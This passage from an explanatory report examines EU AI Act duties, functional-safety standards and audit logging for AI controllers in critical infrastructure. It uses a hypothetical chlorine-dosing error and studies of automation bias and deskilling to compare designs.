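Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The draft's six functions include detecting when maintenance is needed to prevent physical harm to people, yet the help desk puts a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines out of scope because existing safety systems still work independently. It treats one system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk, but not a similar one whose results a person checks. It accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts grid imbalances could mislead market players and affect the stability of the grid, but excludes the system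 on the grounds that it has no direct link to the harm. By this reasoning, a forecasting system whose errors spread through prices and customers, as in the demand forecasting loop, would escape the high-risk duties.

These guidelines are drafts, and the final version may differ. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the date of the amending regulation, whose definition of a safety component appears broader than the draft's.

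### The new date and the older systems

The amendment moved the start date of the duties for high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

A private operator that installs a learned controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside these rules. How long depends largely on what counts as a significant change. A new network with different inputs probably would count. It's less clear whether daily retraining of the same network would, even though a year of retraining may produce a controller that behaves quite differently.

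The duties themselves have not changed, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. National authorities will enforce them for infrastructure. The amendment gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but excludes infrastructure safety components.

### Logging and human oversight

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a street, but not for infrastructure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

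Six months of records may not cover a slow fault. If a predictor's error grows by 1% a month and an engineer notices after a year, the records from before the growth began will be gone unless the operator chose to keep them longer.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

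Neither article requires a person to approve every command, so a learned policy that acts directly can comply. Google's cooling plants, for example, already gave operators an override. But pressing a stop button is safe only if a fallback controller or a practised operator can take over.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working when needed, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure is too high. If a plant's ordinary control system doesn't meet IEC 61511, the main functional safety standard for process plants, the standard requires the protective system to be independent enough that a fault in ordinary control can't disable it. This rule predates learned controllers, but it covers them when they form part of ordinary control. It doesn't specify whether the ordinary control system should contain a predictor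 or a policy.

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, addressed AI specifically in the technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function, as at Yokkaichi, and AI used inside the safety function itself. The report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, including any that AI be kept separate from the safety function.

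CISA and its partners find that current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of infrastructure. The AI standards they list come from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI and cover security rather than safety, and a model that is secure against tampering may still open the wrong valve.

The EU wants standards that give operators a practical way to comply with the AI Act. The two European bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It covers how a company runs its work, so engineers still have no official European answer on where a learned model should sit in a control system.

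### One dosing error in two logs

CISA's example of an audit trail mentions timestamps, inputs and outputs. Those fields would be enough to show that something went wrong, but often not why.

Suppose a waterworks adds chlorine to river water and wants 0.5 milligrams per litre to remain when the water leaves its tank an hour later. Organic matter in the water uses up some of the chlorine. In the separated design, a learned predictor estimates this loss, and a written rule sets

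dose = 0.5 + expected loss

In the direct design, a learned policy sets the dose. Its training rewarded it for staying close to 0.5 at the outlet and for using less chlorine. Both designs keep the dose between 0.8 and 2.5.

A storm makes the river cloudy, but dirt on the cloudiness sensor holds its reading at 2 units when the true value is 20. Both designs send the same command, which leaves too little chlorine in the water. The table shows what a good log would contain for each design, with chlorine in milligrams per litre.

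| Field | Separated design | Direct design |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Source of the command | Dosing controller | AI policy |
| Inputs | Cloudiness 2; water 12 °C; flow 400 m³/h | Cloudiness 2; water 12 °C; flow 400 m³/h |
| Model version | Predictor 31 | Policy 31 |
| Model output | Expected loss 0.6 | Dose 1.1 |
| Rule applied | 0.5 + expected loss | None |
| Limits reached | None | None |
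| Command sent | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Dose confirmed by the pump | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Approved by | Nobody | Nobody |
| Chlorine at the outlet, 15:00 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With either log, an auditor can establish that the pump did as instructed, that no limit interfered, that the water used up 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 of the chlorine, and that the right dose would have been 1.5. An auditor can therefore partly explain what went wrong in a direct design, at least where the plant soon measures the result.

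The auditor can also use the separated log to find where the mistake entered. Recomputing 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 confirms that the rule worked. The predictor forecast a loss of 0.6 but the actual loss was 1.0, so the error was in the forecast. The auditor then reruns predictor 31 with a cloudiness of 20, taken from a laboratory sample. If it forecasts about 1.0, the sensor caused the error, and if it still forecasts 0.6, the model needs work.

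The direct log is consistent with two explanations. The policy may have responded to the low cloudiness reading as if little chlorine would be lost, or it may have learned to save chlorine and accept a weaker result. The first problem calls for a clean sensor, and the second for a new reward and more training. To find out which explanation is right, the auditor runs policy 31 with a cloudiness of 20. A dose of 1.5 would point to the sensor. A dose of 1.2 would show that the policy gives too little chlorine even with a correct reading, but not whether it misjudges the water or gives too much weight to the cost of chlorine. Determining that takes many more runs, and perhaps a look at how the engineers trained the policy.

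Replaying either the predictor or the policy requires a stored copy of the exact model. Replaying the policy may also require any internal state carried over from earlier readings. An operator who keeps only timestamps, inputs and outputs can't replay either one once the model has changed.

### How a separated design loses its advantage

The separated log was useful because "expected loss 0.6" refers to something in the water that people can measure. Suppose the predictor instead gave a "dosing score" of 0.25, and the rule set

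dose = 0.8 + 1.2 × score

The command would again be 1.1, and the auditor could still confirm the arithmetic. But nothing in the tank corresponds to a score of 0.25, so nobody could tell whether it was too low without working backwards from the dose. The audit would be about as hard as for the policy, even though the system's diagram would still show a predictor and a written rule. The same problem arises when a model passes a long list of internal numbers to the next program instead of a named quantity with a unit.

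Engineers can also make written rules unreadable by adding to them. Suppose an early version of the predictor overestimated the loss by 0.3, and an engineer changed the rule to subtract 0.3. A later version no longer overestimates, but the rule still subtracts 0.3. When the new predictor correctly forecasts a loss of 1.0, the rule sets 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.2, which leaves 0.2 at the outlet instead of 0.5.

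The fault lies in the combination of the forecasts and the controller's rule. An auditor who checked only the forecasts would find no error, and one who checked only the controller would find that it applied the rule exactly as written. An auditor would find the fault quickly if the record of changes gave the reason for the 0.3 and the predictor version it was meant for. Without that record, the 0.3 looks like a deliberate choice, and people may hesitate to remove it.

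One such correction is manageable, but over several years a plant may add thresholds for cold water, high flow, weekends and other conditions. Twelve independent yes-or-no conditions have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. An auditor can still recompute any single command from the log, but can no longer tell from reading the rules how the plant will behave in a new situation. They would have to run the rules on many cases, as they would with a learned policy.

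Operators can prevent much of this by giving every threshold an owner, a reason and a review date, and by retesting the whole set whenever the predictor changes. The separated design requires this work for as long as it is in use.

### Do people catch wrong advice?

Both the guidance and the AI Act depend heavily on human oversight. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. They give no figures for either risk.

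The clearest experiments come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the supplied rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Even the experts followed wrong ratings often enough that their approval would have been a weak safeguard.

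Unlike a radiologist, a control room operator can often see the effect of a decision within minutes and correct it. But the operator may also receive hundreds of recommendations a day, nearly all of them sound, and may have other alarms to attend to, which could make a bad recommendation easier to miss. The experiment shows that qualified people can fail at this kind of check, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often grid or plant operators would fail.

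The agencies also advise operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real faults. Suppose a model checks a pump 100,000 times, and the pump has a fault in 100 of those checks. If the model detects 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other checks, it raises 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 22 is real. Although the model is 98% accurate, an operator who has found nothing wrong after the last 20 alarms has good reason to respond more slowly to the next one.

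An operator can test how well its staff check recommendations. In a training simulator, instructors can mix wrong recommendations with sound ones and count how many of the wrong ones staff catch. In the live plant, audit logs like the one for the dosing error should record how long each approval took, along with the name of the person who gave it. If most approvals come within two seconds of a recommendation that takes 30 seconds to read, staff aren't checking much.

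### Losing the skill to take over

A study of colonoscopy gives some evidence that people can lose a skill after working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

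The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. Spotting things on a screen is also a different skill from running a distillation column by hand. Still, the drop appeared within a few months among experienced doctors who continued to do some examinations without AI, and plant operators may go much longer without practice. At Yokkaichi, where the fallback is manual control, nobody outside the companies knows how well the staff could still operate manually.

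The agencies recommend training staff to operate equipment manually and to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, a second temperature sensor or their own senses. Both designs need this training, because staff can forget how to estimate demand or how to operate a valve. It matters more where a person is the fallback. A separated design usually has a conventional controller that can keep working with a simple substitute for the forecast, such as yesterday's demand, but an operator who takes over from a learned policy may have to control the equipment alone.
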